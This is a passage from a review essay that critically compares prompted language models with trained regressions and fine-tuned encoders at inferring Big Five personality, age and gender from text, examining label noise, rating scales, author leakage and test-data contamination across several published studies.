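The rating model, the questionnaire and the number of messages were the same throughout, so neither label noise nor differences in the model's ability can explain these gaps. GPT-4 did better in the assessment chats because the chatbot's questions led people to talk about things related to their traits. A low correlation on one kind of text therefore cannot show that a model lacks depth. GPT-4 would seem almost unable to detect personality if it were tested only on requests for help, but better than Park and colleagues' trained model if it were tested only on assessment chats.

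Peters and colleagues write that their ratings were more accurate than earlier ones from static text, including those of trained models. But they did not train a model on the chats, and a word-count model might also have beaten its usual .38 on transcripts of people who had just answered questions about their social lives and worries. As with Wright and colleagues' diaries, people may have disclosed so much about their traits that rating those traits took little insight.

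The ratings were poorly calibrated even where the correlations were good. Pooled across all the chats, GPT-4 rated people lower than they rated themselves on every trait, by between about 0.4 points (openness) and 1.6 points (neuroticism). Its accuracy varied little between social groups. Only two of 25 comparisons of correlations by gender, age, race, education and income were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. People found the covert assessment version about as natural and pleasant as the acquaintance version.

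### The Kent State interviews

Researchers at Kent State University have published four comparisons based on the same interviews and ten-item questionnaire. They pooled the interviews from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. The 555 interviewees were 103 firefighters, 61 patients with multiple sclerosis, 254 adults who had suffered an injury or trauma, 84 first-year students and 53 other adults. Each described the previous day and then answered questions about topics such as work, coping and upsetting events, for up to three minutes per question. The transcripts average 2,955 words, and 518 interviewees completed the questionnaire.

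In September 2025, Zhu and colleagues compared prompting, embedding regression and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and the open model Llama 3.1 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. They tried three ranks, which set the size of these matrices. No correlation reached .26. In 2026 they published a new comparison, with very different results for some methods. The table shows the results of both comparisons, with the best rank for each LoRA model.

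| Year and method | Open. | Consc. | Extra. | Agree. | Neur. | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted | .02 | .25 | .04 | .13 | .07 | .10 |
| 2025: RoBERTa, LoRA | .25 | .14 | .14 | .17 | .23 | .19 |
| 2025: Llama 3.1, LoRA | −.06 | .16 | −.13 | .10 | .09 | .03 |
| 2025: regression on small OpenAI embeddings | .05 | .07 | .09 | .12 | −.05 | .06 |
| 2026: GPT-5 Mini, prompted | −.03 | .16 | −.09 | .07 | −.03 | .01 |
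| 2026: RoBERTa, LoRA | .26 | .35 | .15 | .18 | .25 | .24 |
| 2026: Llama 2, LoRA | .13 | .03 | .02 | .33 | .11 | .12 |
| 2026: regression on small OpenAI embeddings | .19 | .48 | .10 | .45 | .12 | .27 |
| 2026: regression on large OpenAI embeddings | .06 | .57 | .25 | .53 | .25 | .33 |
| 2026: GPT-4.1 Mini, fine-tuned, first run | −.09 | .69 | .39 | .63 | .42 | .41 |
| 2026: GPT-4.1 Mini, fine-tuned, second run | −.14 | .72 | .17 | .63 | .40 | .36 |

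Taken alone, the 2025 results fit the view that the text and questionnaires limit every method, since every method did poorly. But the 20% test set contains only about 104 people, so each correlation has a standard error of about .10. If the trained models had no predictive ability and their 40 correlations were independent, the highest would still be about .21 by chance, not far below RoBERTa's best of .255. The order of the methods in 2025 is therefore mostly noise, and a real difference of .10 between two of them could easily have gone unnoticed.

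#### What the prompted models got wrong

In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (December 2025) tested prompting with GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model. They also had the models predict the ten questionnaire answers one by one. The highest correlation was .27, for "tends to be lazy". For "is outgoing, sociable", every model's correlation was negative.

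Randomness in the answers did not explain their weak match with the questionnaire scores. When GPT-4.1 Mini rated 50 of the interviewees three times, agreement between the rounds was .81 or higher for every trait, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Different models also agreed fairly well when they gave trait scores directly, at .54 to .76, but only at .11 to .34 when they reasoned step by step first. As with the Italian Facebook posts, the models evidently used the same cues, which had little to do with the questionnaire scores.

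More text helped only up to a point. Correlations were mostly below .06 when the model received the first 100 words. They were highest with 1,000 words, at .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, and the full transcript did not raise them further. The length of the interviews therefore does not seem to have been the main limit. The researchers name the model as GPT-4.1 Mini, but it is GPT-4o Mini in an earlier version of the work by Zhu, Jin and Coifman.

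One case shows how hard it is to tell whether a text is uninformative or the model has read it badly. A participant described a very social week of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model rated this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the self-report was 2.0. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models mistake temporary states for lasting traits. An advocate of the ceiling view could reply that an account of one unusual week doesn't show what the person is usually like. But a reader who understands people well would know that recruitment events make anyone's week more social, and would give a more cautious rating. The text may limit how accurate even the best rating can be, but it does not explain a rating as high as 4.5.

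The way the researchers prepared the text may also have made the models less accurate. Before prompting, they removed punctuation and very common words, using a standard list that includes "I" and "not". "I am not anxious" would become "anxious", which gives a language model little more information than a word counter gets. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in 2026 the researchers gave GPT-5 Mini the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions included, and its correlations still averaged only .01.

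#### The disagreement between 2025 and 2026

In the 2026 paper, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini reached .72 for conscientiousness, so any limit set by these interviews and questionnaires must be at least about that high, not below .26. The paper's significance tests imply that the researchers scored the prompts on all 518 people and the trained models on about 104. Even with so few test people, the fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-5 Mini's .16 is far too large to be due to chance.

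But one change between the two papers is hard to explain. Both papers used ridge regression on embeddings from the same small OpenAI model, with 80% of the people for training. Yet the correlation rose from .07 in 2025 to .48 in 2026 for conscientiousness, and from .12 to .45 for agreeableness. Choosing different test people would rarely cause differences this large, and RoBERTa's results barely changed for most traits. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the increases.

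The best correlations are also suspiciously high. The correlation for conscientiousness is .72, and dividing it by the square root of the score's estimated reliability, .69, to correct for measurement error gives .87. For that figure to be right, an interview about stressful experiences would have to contain most of the information that a perfectly reliable questionnaire could measure. In the Czech study, partners' ratings of conscientiousness correlated with self-reports at only .29.

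The pooling of the five groups might explain part of this. The interview questions differed between groups, so a transcript makes it obvious whether the speaker is a firefighter, a patient or a student. If the groups also differ in their average scores, a trained model can achieve a good correlation by learning to predict each group's average, even if it can't distinguish between people in the same group. A prompted model has no access to those averages. For group membership alone to produce a correlation of .70, differences between the groups would have to account for about half of the variation in scores. Personality differences that large would be surprising, but differences in how the original studies recorded or scored the questionnaire could also produce that much variation.

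Another result fits this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues trained the regression on only 82 people, its correlation for conscientiousness was .58, higher than the .48 it reached with all 414. A model can learn an obvious cue, such as the type of interview, from few examples, but it usually needs thousands to learn subtle links between words and traits. The researchers instead suggest that the cause was using the same ridge penalty for every sample size. Calculating the correlations within each group would show how much the groups matter. Until someone reports these, the 2026 results are weak evidence that the interviews contain that much information about individual personality. The results also come from a single split of the data, and the two fine-tuning runs probably used the same test people, so their agreement adds little evidence.

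### Gaps that a ceiling cannot explain

Label noise shrinks the differences between methods along with their scores. If two methods have true correlations of .50 and .40 and the labels have a reliability of .50, the observed correlations are .35 and .28. The gap falls from .10 to .07, and a study needs about twice as many people to detect it. In a test with 100 or 200 people, such methods would often seem equal or swap ranks, which explains much of why scores are so close together in small studies.

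If one method repeatedly beats another on the same texts and labels, the weaker method must have failed to use some of the available information. Random label noise cannot explain a consistent gap, because it multiplies every method's correlation by the same factor. Nor can information missing from the text, because all the methods have the same text.

The earlier comparisons contain such gaps. On statuses by Facebook users who had completed equally long questionnaires, GPT-4's average correlation was .10 lower than that of Park and colleagues' model, so such statuses evidently allow much better predictions than GPT-4 made. Amin and colleagues' comparison on video transcripts is more direct evidence, because every predictor judged the same pairs of speakers and the network with RoBERTa vectors clearly beat GPT-4.

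These gaps need not reflect a better understanding of people. Besides random noise, questionnaire scores contain systematic errors. For example, some kinds of people tend to describe themselves generously. A trained model can learn these errors from its labels and so predict the scores more accurately. A prompted model that correctly judged an author's actual behaviour would lose accuracy wherever the author's self-image differed from that behaviour. Zhu and colleagues make a related point in describing their target as self-reported scores, not personality itself.

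An extreme form of the ceiling view would be that ordinary posts add almost nothing to a general idea of how people answer questionnaires. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this. The researchers gave GPT-4 and three smaller open models posts by particular Facebook users and had the models answer the BFI-2 as those users would. Providing posts did not consistently reduce the error compared with providing none, and neither did adding more text. The models did best on people near the middle of each scale and often gave central scores to people at the extremes.

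However, prediction error is an insensitive measure of how much a text contributes to a prediction. If a perfectly calibrated model's predictions correlate at .30 with people's actual scores, its typical error is only about 5% smaller than that of a rule that gives everyone the average score, because √(1 − .30²) is about .95. A model that spreads its ratings too widely can easily lose this small advantage while still ranking people better than chance. The finding is therefore compatible with the correlations of about .3 that Peters and Matz obtained from GPT-4 on similar posts.

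Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of posts. GPT-4 turned these into consistent questionnaire answers more reliably than the other models, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Its difficulty with the posts was therefore mostly in inferring traits from them, and the trained models' results on Facebook show that some of the information it missed is in the text.

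## Whether the two kinds of model are compared on equal terms

A trained model can beat a prompted one on the same texts without understanding people any better, because the labels it was trained on also carry information about the test that the prompted model isn't given. The more of the gap that comes from this information, the less the gap shows about which model understands people better.

### What the labels teach

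Suppose a researcher trains a ridge regression on Facebook users with extraversion scores from 1 to 5. The intercept sets the model's average prediction to the training group's average score. The ridge penalty keeps predictions close to that average when the text contains little evidence. If half the group scored above 3.2, the researcher can also use 3.2 as the cutoff between high and low.

A prompted model usually gets only the name of the trait and the ends of the scale. It has to estimate what an average person scores, how rare a score of 4.5 is, and whether a moderately outgoing person counts as high. A model could judge personality very well and still get these wrong, because they depend on the questionnaire and the people who answered it.

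The regression also learns from the labels how traits showed in people's writing on a particular platform in particular years. This is closer to knowledge of people, but it is tied to that platform and period. A link between extraversion and "omg" among young Facebook users around 2010 may be useless for judging extraversion from a job interview.

### The right order on the wrong scale

Five invented people show how much the scale alone can matter. The researcher counts a self-report of 3.0 or more as high.

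| Person | Self-report | Prompted rating | Rescaled rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 2.0 | 3.50 | 2.0 |
| Chloe | 2.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Dev | 3.5 | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| Eva | 4.0 | 4.50 | 4.0 |

The prompted model puts all five people in the right order, and its ratings have a correlation of 1 with the self-reports. But every rating is above 3.0, so the model labels everyone high. It is right only about Dev and Eva, which gives an accuracy of 40% and a macro F1 of 0.29. Labelling everyone low would have given an accuracy of 60%.

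The ratings average 3.85 and the self-reports 2.7, and the ratings are only half as spread out. The repair is

rescaled rating = 2.7 + 2 × (rating − 3.85).

This leaves the order unchanged and gets all five labels right. It requires only the average and spread of the self-reports, which a researcher can estimate from a small labelled group.

Real ratings correlate imperfectly with self-reports, and then the spread matters in another way. If the labels have a standard deviation of s, the predictions have a standard deviation of t, and the two correlate at r, the mean squared error is

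(difference between the averages)² + s² + t² − 2rst.

The error is lowest when the averages match and t = rs. A predictor with a correlation of .38 should therefore spread its predictions only 38% as widely as the labels, which gives a mean squared error of (1 − r²)s², or 0.86s². If it spreads its predictions as widely as the labels, its error is 2(1 − r)s², or 1.24s². This is 45% higher, and worse than giving everyone the average score, which has an error of s². Training a regression keeps its predictions close to the average, but a prompted model has no information about how close its predictions should be.

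Comparisons that use squared error or fixed cutoffs can therefore make a prompted model look much worse than it would if judged on how well it ranks people. This may partly explain why GPT-3 did worse when it had to choose among three classes. But differences of scale can't explain every gap. GPT-4 still trailed the trained networks when Amin and colleagues asked only which of two speakers showed more of a trait, and it trailed Park and colleagues' model in correlation, which ignores such differences.

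### Reddit comments

In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared a prompted model with trained ones by squared error. They used comments from PANDORA users with Big Five scores, and removed duplicates, non-English comments and comments of fewer than 30 words. This left 935,102 comments, averaging 90 words. They treated each comment as a separate sample and labelled it with its author's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

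The researchers turned the comments into vectors with either RoBERTa or a small OpenAI embedding model. They trained a neural network on 80% of the comments, used another 10% to choose its settings, and tested it on the last 10%. The network reads its input in both directions and learns which parts to weight most. GPT-4o rated the test comments from 1 to 5 without being given any examples. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

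| Trait | Network on OpenAI vectors | Network on RoBERTa vectors | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 418 | 496 | 669 |
| Conscientiousness | 546 | 641 | 767 |
| Extraversion | 510 | 610 | 848 |
| Agreeableness | 600 | 703 | 919 |
| Neuroticism | 560 | 642 | 625 |
| Average | 527 | 618 | 766 |

GPT-4o's error was 45% higher than that of the network using OpenAI vectors, so the network's error was 31% lower, not 45% lower as Maharjan and colleagues report. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 23 points for the network and 28 for GPT-4o. On neuroticism, GPT-4o did slightly better than the network using RoBERTa vectors.

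Much of the gap could come from how the predictions are scaled. If two predictors both correlated with the labels at .38 but only one had learned to keep its predictions near the average, the other's squared error would be 45% higher, as calculated above. Some traits also had averages far from the middle of the scale, with a range from 39.5 for conscientiousness to 63.6 for openness. Answering 50 every time would add 86 to the average squared error, compared with giving the true average for each trait. That is more than a third of the difference between GPT-4o and the better network. GPT-4o did best on neuroticism, the trait with the average closest to 50.

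Maharjan and colleagues also don't explain how they compared answers from 1 to 5 with labels from 0 to 100. Multiplying by 20 turns a 3 into 60, but stretching the scale so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100 turns it into 50. The labels also mixed different measures, since more than half of the comments came from people who had reported test scores, and most of the rest came from people who had reported percentiles, which depend on the group that a test compares people with. Maharjan and colleagues give neither a correlation for GPT-4o nor the error of a rule that predicts the average for everyone, so it is impossible to tell how well GPT-4o ranked the commenters.

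The prompt was also a poor fit. It told GPT-4o to evaluate someone's "responses to five questions", although the text was a Reddit comment.

#### Recognising the author

The trained networks probably had a larger advantage from the way the comments were divided into training and test sets. The dataset had at most 1,568 authors, so each wrote about 600 comments on average. Maharjan and colleagues don't describe any step to keep each author's comments in the same set. If they split the comments at random, a typical test author also had hundreds of comments in the training data, all labelled with the same scores. A network could learn that comments about a certain town and video game come from an author with an openness score of 80. It could then predict the score well for that author's other comments without having learned anything about openness.

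The networks' accuracy suggests that this happened. In a second experiment, Maharjan and colleagues split each trait at its median and reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen comment by a high scorer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen comment by a low scorer. If actual and predicted scores follow a joint normal distribution, then

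AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2).

The network that used OpenAI vectors had an AUROC of .82 or .83 on every trait, which corresponds to a correlation of about .68. That is nearly as high as the correlation between people's scores when they take the same questionnaire twice, and far above the .38 that Park and colleagues achieved with about 4,100 words per person. A 90-word comment is very unlikely to contain that much information about its author's personality.

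The same experiment included a network trained on 133 word-based measures, most of them LIWC categories. Its AUROC was .63 to .66, equivalent to a correlation of about .33. The vectors may have outperformed these measures because they contain better information about personality, but they also contain more detail about a comment's topic, which makes its author easier to recognise. Giving the network both kinds of input lowered its AUROC to about the level of the word-based measures alone, so the training seems to have been unreliable too. Repeating the experiment with test authors absent from the training data would show how much of the networks' accuracy remains.

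#### What better vectors would mean

If a regression on vectors from inside a language model predicted the traits of new authors better than the same model's prompted answers did, even after those answers were rescaled, the vectors would contain information about the traits that the answers left out. The model's prompted accuracy would then understate what it had extracted from the text. The model might not connect this information with the traits, or its later training might have trained it to give cautious, flattering ratings.

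The result would still not show that the language model represents the author. A vector that records only topics and vocabulary can yield good predictions, because the regression learns from the labels which topics go with which scores. The regression, not the language model, would then supply the link between text and trait.

Maharjan and colleagues' comparison cannot support even the weaker conclusion about extracted information, because the vectors and the answers came from different models. OpenAI trained the embedding model to give similar texts similar vectors, and GPT-4o to write replies. The information represented in the embedding model is no evidence of what GPT-4o represents. Researchers could take the vectors and the answers from the same network if they used an open model.

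### Interviews scored by training and by prompting

Sylvara, Wang and colleagues gave the prompted model much more of the information that labels usually provide (*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed). A chatbot asked 130 American students and 88 working adults 15 questions, three for each trait, about how they had behaved in situations at work. Three trained raters scored the answers on five-point scales that described the behaviour deserving each score.

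The researchers trained a model to predict the human ratings from vectors produced by DistilBERT, a small encoder. They added 203 earlier interviews with Swiss adults to the training data, making 421 people in total. They trained on nine tenths of the data, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until everyone had a prediction. The prompted model, Llama 3.1, received the question, the answer and the descriptions of behaviour that the raters had used, but no scored examples.

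The table shows the results for the students. The first three columns of results give the average score, with the standard deviation in brackets. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism.

| Trait | Human raters | Trained on vectors | Llama 3.1, prompted | Correlation with raters: trained | Correlation with raters: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.97 (0.65) | 3.08 (0.20) | 2.44 (0.75) | .56 | .71 |
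| Conscientiousness | 3.11 (0.63) | 3.14 (0.19) | 2.84 (0.75) | .62 | .71 |
| Extraversion | 3.13 (0.58) | 3.14 (0.14) | 2.80 (0.71) | .38 | .56 |
| Agreeableness | 3.23 (0.66) | 3.26 (0.17) | 3.14 (0.64) | .62 | .70 |
| Emotional stability | 3.06 (0.74) | 3.08 (0.18) | 3.52 (0.77) | .60 | .72 |

Llama agreed more closely with the raters on every trait, although only the trained model had learned from their ratings. Among the working adults, the average correlations were .73 for Llama and .66 for the trained model.

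The averages and spreads show the effect of the labels. The trained model's averages are almost exactly right, and its predictions stay close to them. Llama's scores are about as spread out as the raters', but its averages are too low for openness and too high for emotional stability. For openness, the formula for squared error gives about 0.33 for the trained model and 0.57 for Llama. From these errors alone, the trained model looks clearly better. But Llama is more accurate when both models' scores are optimally rescaled, with an error of about 0.21 compared with 0.29 for the trained model.

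The trained model also distinguished less between the traits than the raters or Llama did. Among the students, its scores for different traits correlated at .55 on average, compared with .27 for the raters' scores and .31 for Llama's. With only a few hundred people to learn from, it may have learned mostly what a good answer looks like in general. Nearly half of its training group had also spoken their answers in Swiss German, averaging 166 words per question, while the others had typed theirs in English, averaging 48.

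The self-reports are a fairer basis for comparison because neither method learned from them. Llama's scores correlated with them at .20 among the students and .22 among the working adults. The trained model's scores correlated at .14 and .04, and the human raters' at .23 and .17. Llama therefore did about as well as the raters, although samples this small leave a wide margin of error. Sylvara and colleagues also tested whether each method's scores improved on the self-reports in predicting six outcomes, including stress and job satisfaction, that neither method had been fitted to. There were 60 tests for each method, one for every combination of trait, outcome and sample. The trained model's scores helped significantly in 11 tests and Llama's in 9, compared with about 3 expected by chance, so the two methods were about equally useful for predicting these outcomes.

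#### When training wins

By contrast, Chawota, Speer and colleagues found in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that zero-shot scores agreed least with self-reports and scores from fine-tuned language models agreed most, though every method showed some validity.

The size of the training group may explain part of the difference. Chawota and colleagues adjusted the language models' weights, which may explain part of it too. The targets also differed. Sylvara and colleagues' raters followed written rules, and Llama received those rules in its prompt. Nobody can write down how people turn their experience of themselves into questionnaire scores, so a model has to learn this from examples.

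Chawota and colleagues also trained models to predict people's direct evaluations of the answers, and the predictions correlated with these evaluations at .83 on average. A trained model can therefore reproduce human judgements of a text very well, so most of the difficulty in predicting self-reports must have another source. Part of it came from the questions. Those designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones because the answers contained more information about that trait.

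### New platforms and populations

Testing the trained model on people and texts unlike its training data also makes the comparison more equal, because what it learned about the scale and local word habits may no longer apply. *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text* (2019) argues that testing a model only on the kind of text it learned from is not enough, since superficial differences in language and form could disrupt its predictions. The paper's model learned from online forum texts that psychology students had rated for personality.

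*Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) reviews this and other transfer tests. On two new collections of text with self-reported traits, the forum model's R² was below zero for every prediction. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels, so a negative value means that predicting the average for everyone would have been more accurate. The negative values may again be partly a matter of scale. If predictions have the right average and are as spread out as the labels, R² equals 2r − 1, which is negative for any correlation below .50. The labels had also changed from strangers' ratings to self-reports. A trained model applied to new collections is much like a prompted one, because neither has been fitted to the scale of the new labels.

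Other models kept some of their accuracy. The same review describes a test in which models were trained on one personality dataset and tested on another, with one of the two drawn from Facebook. Accuracy fell from 67% to 60% in one direction and from 61% to 53% in the other, but stayed at or above the baseline. *Personal-ITY* (2020) tested models that predict Italian users' personality across YouTube and Twitter. Scores dropped substantially but always stayed above the majority-class baseline.

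How much accuracy a model loses on a new platform seems to depend on its inputs. *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress using Social Media* (2018) found that models trained on Facebook to predict stress lost about 5% of their performance on Twitter, but the models that used topics lost about 50%. LIWC's fixed categories were stable across the two platforms. Park and colleagues' model also relies partly on topics, which reflect what people discuss on one platform. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022) estimated age, gender, depression, life satisfaction and stress from the same people's Facebook posts and text messages. As its title indicates, the differences between the two did not prevent models from generalising. Models may lose less accuracy in a different medium when the people stay the same.

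Few studies have tested a prompted model and a transferred trained model on the same text. The GPT-3 study came close, because its ridge model was trained on other, much younger Facebook users, and it still scored higher than GPT-3. *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026), an Auburn University dissertation, applied established trained models and large language models to chatbot conversations in which 133 people discussed their vocational interests. The conversations were not designed to reveal personality, so the text was off-topic for both kinds of model. Both did about equally well on personality and intellect, but the language models were better at keeping different traits apart and at inferring emotional intelligence. With 133 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference on personality, but the trained models had no clear lead on text unlike the kind they were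 trained on.

### How many labelled authors training takes

A prompted model's accuracy is much more impressive if it matches a model trained on 5,000 labelled authors than if it matches one trained on 50. Ganesan, Matero and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP*, measured how accuracy grows with the number of labelled authors, using myPersonality's Facebook users. They averaged each user's RoBERTa vectors, reduced each average from 768 numbers to 128, and trained a ridge regression on 100 or 500 users. They repeated this with ten random training groups and tested on 5,000 other users.

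They corrected their correlations for measurement error, as Lynn and colleagues did. The table undoes this correction by multiplying the correlations by 0.73. It also includes results from other samples of the same Facebook users, for both prompting and Park and colleagues' model.

| Predictor | Labelled users | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on RoBERTa vectors | 100 | .14 | .18 |
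| Regression on RoBERTa vectors | 500 | .25 | .28 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0 | .29 | .28 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0 | .32 | .33 |
| Park and colleagues' model | 66,732 | .42 | .43 |

On these two traits, GPT-4, prompted in 2023, predicted better than a regression trained on 500 labelled users. Increasing the training group from 100 to 500 users raised the regression's correlations by about .10 to .12. If the next fivefold increase added as much, the regression would match GPT-4 at around 1,100 to 1,300 users. Gains usually shrink as training groups grow, so the number needed is probably higher, perhaps a few thousand. The comparison slightly favours the prompted models, because all of their users had answered 100 questions and many of the regression's users had answered fewer.

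The number of labelled people a trained model needs to match a prompted one also depends on the kind of text. In the job interviews, training on about 380 people at a time was not enough for the trained model to match Llama. In the Kent State interviews, where prompting barely worked, several methods trained on about 414 people did better than prompting.

The training method also matters when labels are scarce. Ganesan and colleagues' 2021 study compared regression on fixed vectors with fine-tuning the top two layers of RoBERTa, using at most 20 messages per user. With 500 labelled users, fine-tuning gave a macro F1 of .60 for gender, compared with .74 for the fixed vectors. For age, the correlation was .64 with fine-tuning and .66 with the fixed vectors. A prompted model that beats an encoder fine-tuned on a few hundred people might therefore not beat regression on fixed vectors trained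 with the same labels.

### Examples in the prompt

Researchers can also make the comparison more equal by adding some labelled examples to the language model's prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. *Prompting-in-a-Series* (2025) distinguishes one-shot prompting, which includes one solved example, from few-shot prompting, which includes a small number.

There is little evidence on this for personality. Ji and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one labelled example, which barely helped on the essays and lowered its accuracy on the tweets. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, the limit on input length left room for only one example. They add that a single problematic text among several examples can produce an invalid answer. They recommend that future studies try few-shot prompting and calibrated rules for deciding between high and low. Newer models accept much longer inputs, so length should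 no longer be the main obstacle.

A handful of labelled examples should help with the scale much more than with the ranking. The average score of 25 randomly chosen people has a standard error of about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is precise enough to remove most of the error from GPT-4o's neuroticism ratings on the essays, which were nearly two standard deviations too high. Almost nothing can be learned from 25 people about which words go with a trait, since even 100 labelled users supported only weak predictions in the Facebook data. If few-shot prompting greatly improved a model's ranking of people, the improvement would have to come mostly from the model's original training. Using the same 25 people to rescale the zero-shot ratings would be a useful comparison, because rescaling fixes the average and spread without changing the order.

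### Exposure to the test data

A prompted model may have an unfair advantage of its own, because developers train language models on much of the public internet, including copies of datasets that researchers later use to test them. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports an example involving CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences with the names marked. When asked for the start of the dataset's training data, ChatGPT reproduced the opening lines with their labels. People had uploaded the dataset several times to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

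The student essays are also on GitHub, at an address that Di Cursi and colleagues give. If a language model's training data included the essays with their writers' labels, the model might reproduce some of the labels from memory. Training on the essays alone would help it much less. The method in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) could be adapted to tell these cases apart if the training corpus is open to inspection. It searches for exact copies of test items and considers only tasks whose items have at least two parts, because finding the parts together in one document suggests that the document contains the dataset itself. The equivalent here would be to search for an essay together with its labels, though exact matching would miss copies with small changes.

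GPT-4o's results on the essays show no obvious sign that it recalled the labels. Its correlations correspond to an accuracy of about 59%, in line with other methods and far below the doubtful published score of 80.9%. This doesn't rule out recall, because a model that recalled the labels of 18% of the writers and guessed the rest would also be right 59% of the time. The size of its errors on neuroticism is better evidence against recall, since a model that had learned the labels should have predicted roughly the right numbers of high and low scorers.

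Prompted models have done as well on texts that they are less likely to have seen with labels. GPT-4 reached an average correlation of .31 on Facebook statuses from a collection that closed to researchers in 2018, and .44 on assessment chats written in February 2024, after OpenAI had released the model. Exposure to labeled texts is therefore not needed to explain correlations of about .3, though it may have improved the results on the essays.

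The people in PANDORA had posted both their comments and their test results on Reddit, so both could have been in a language model's training data. To benefit, GPT-4o would have had to link a single anonymous comment to its writer and then to that person's scores. Its large errors in Maharjan and colleagues' test give no sign that it could.

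## Age and gender, where the labels are nearly exact

Age and gender labels contain far less noise than questionnaire scores, so if a prompted model trails a trained one by a wide margin, noise is unlikely to be the reason. High accuracy is also possible when people have written enough. On Facebook text, trained word-based models reached about 92% accuracy for gender and correlations above .8 for age. A wide gap would therefore mean that the weaker method had missed information in the text.

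Age and gender are also a favourable test of the view that language models learn about people by learning to predict words, because both affect word choice more than personality does. Failure to predict them would therefore count more against that view than failure to predict agreeableness. Success would be weaker evidence of insight into character, because a writer who mentions "my 40th birthday" reveals their age directly.

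### Zero-shot profiling before ChatGPT

In *Zero and Few-shot Learning for Author Profiling*, Chinea-Rios, Müller and colleagues (2022) believed they were the first to try to predict authors' characteristics without labelled examples. They used smaller models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (as "Emma likes cats" follows from "Emma loves cats"), rather than prompting a GPT-type model. To predict gender in English, their best model compared each of an author's texts with the statements "I'm a female" and "I'm a male". The program then added up each statement's probabilities across all the author's texts and chose the label with the higher total.

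One version of the method processed the text and the statement together. Another turned them into separate vectors and measured their similarity. The data came from the PAN author-profiling contests, with 2,880 labelled authors for gender in English but only 152 for age. The table gives percentage accuracy on new authors.

| Predictor | Gender, English | Gender, Spanish | Age group, English | Age group, Spanish |
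|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner, trained | 82.3 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| Trained on strings of 1 to 5 characters | 79.2 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 69.5 |
| Trained on how often terms occur in each class | 74.7 | 71.9 | 85.2 | 78.4 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 53.2 | 53.8 | 73.1 | 50.0 |
| Zero-shot, text and statement together | 75.3 | 68.3 | 63.4 | 21.6 |
| Zero-shot, vectors compared | 38.0 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 48.6 |

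On gender in English texts, the better zero-shot version came within 4 points of a simple model based on character strings. It beat XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, by 22 points only because the fine-tuning had failed and the encoder gave nearly everyone the same label. On age, the zero-shot versions trailed both count-based models by at least 10 points. The version that did better on gender got only 21.6% of the Spanish age groups right, whereas always answering "25 to 34" would have been right half the time.

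Chinea-Rios and colleagues also used some labelled data to choose the statement for each task. They tried several statements per task (eight for English gender) and kept whichever worked best.

The 38% accuracy for gender in English is too low to come from guessing. Half of the 2,400 test authors were women, so guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 1 point. The vectors must have contained information about gender that the method applied the wrong way round. Swapping its two answers would have raised the accuracy to 62%.

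### Italian Twitter users

*DADIT* (Lupo, Bose and colleagues, 2024) provides a more informative comparison for GPT-3.5. Its dataset contains tweets and profiles from about 20,000 Italian Twitter users. The team took gender from users' full names, which almost always indicate it in Italian, and age from statements in profiles or tweets. When three team members checked the labels, they found that more than 99% of the gender labels and 94% to 97% of the age labels were correct. All 1,119 test users had labels that had passed such checks.

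The researchers then removed the easiest clues by withholding users' names from every text classifier in the main comparison and masking ages and birth years in the profiles and tweets. Each model received the profile text followed by recent tweets, up to a length limit. The trained model was a version of XLM-RoBERTa already adapted to Twitter, which they fine-tuned on 17,262 users. They prompted GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, an open model from Google. All F1 scores are macro-averaged.

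| Predictor | Gender, F1 | Gender, accuracy | Age group, F1 | Age group, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | .392 | 64.4% | .159 | 46.8% |
| Flan-T5, no examples | .754 | 76.8% | .340 | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | .769 | 77.7% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, a few examples | .774 | 78.0% | .314 | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | .868 | 88.1% | .602 | 66.4% |

GPT-3.5 had about four times as much text per user as the encoder. With the same amount of text and no examples, its F1 for gender was .752, almost .12 lower than the encoder's. With 1,119 users, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

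A badly placed cutoff doesn't explain the gap either. If the correctly labelled men are a share a of all users, the correctly labelled women a share b, and the errors a share e, then

macro F1 = a / (2a + e) + b / (2b + e).

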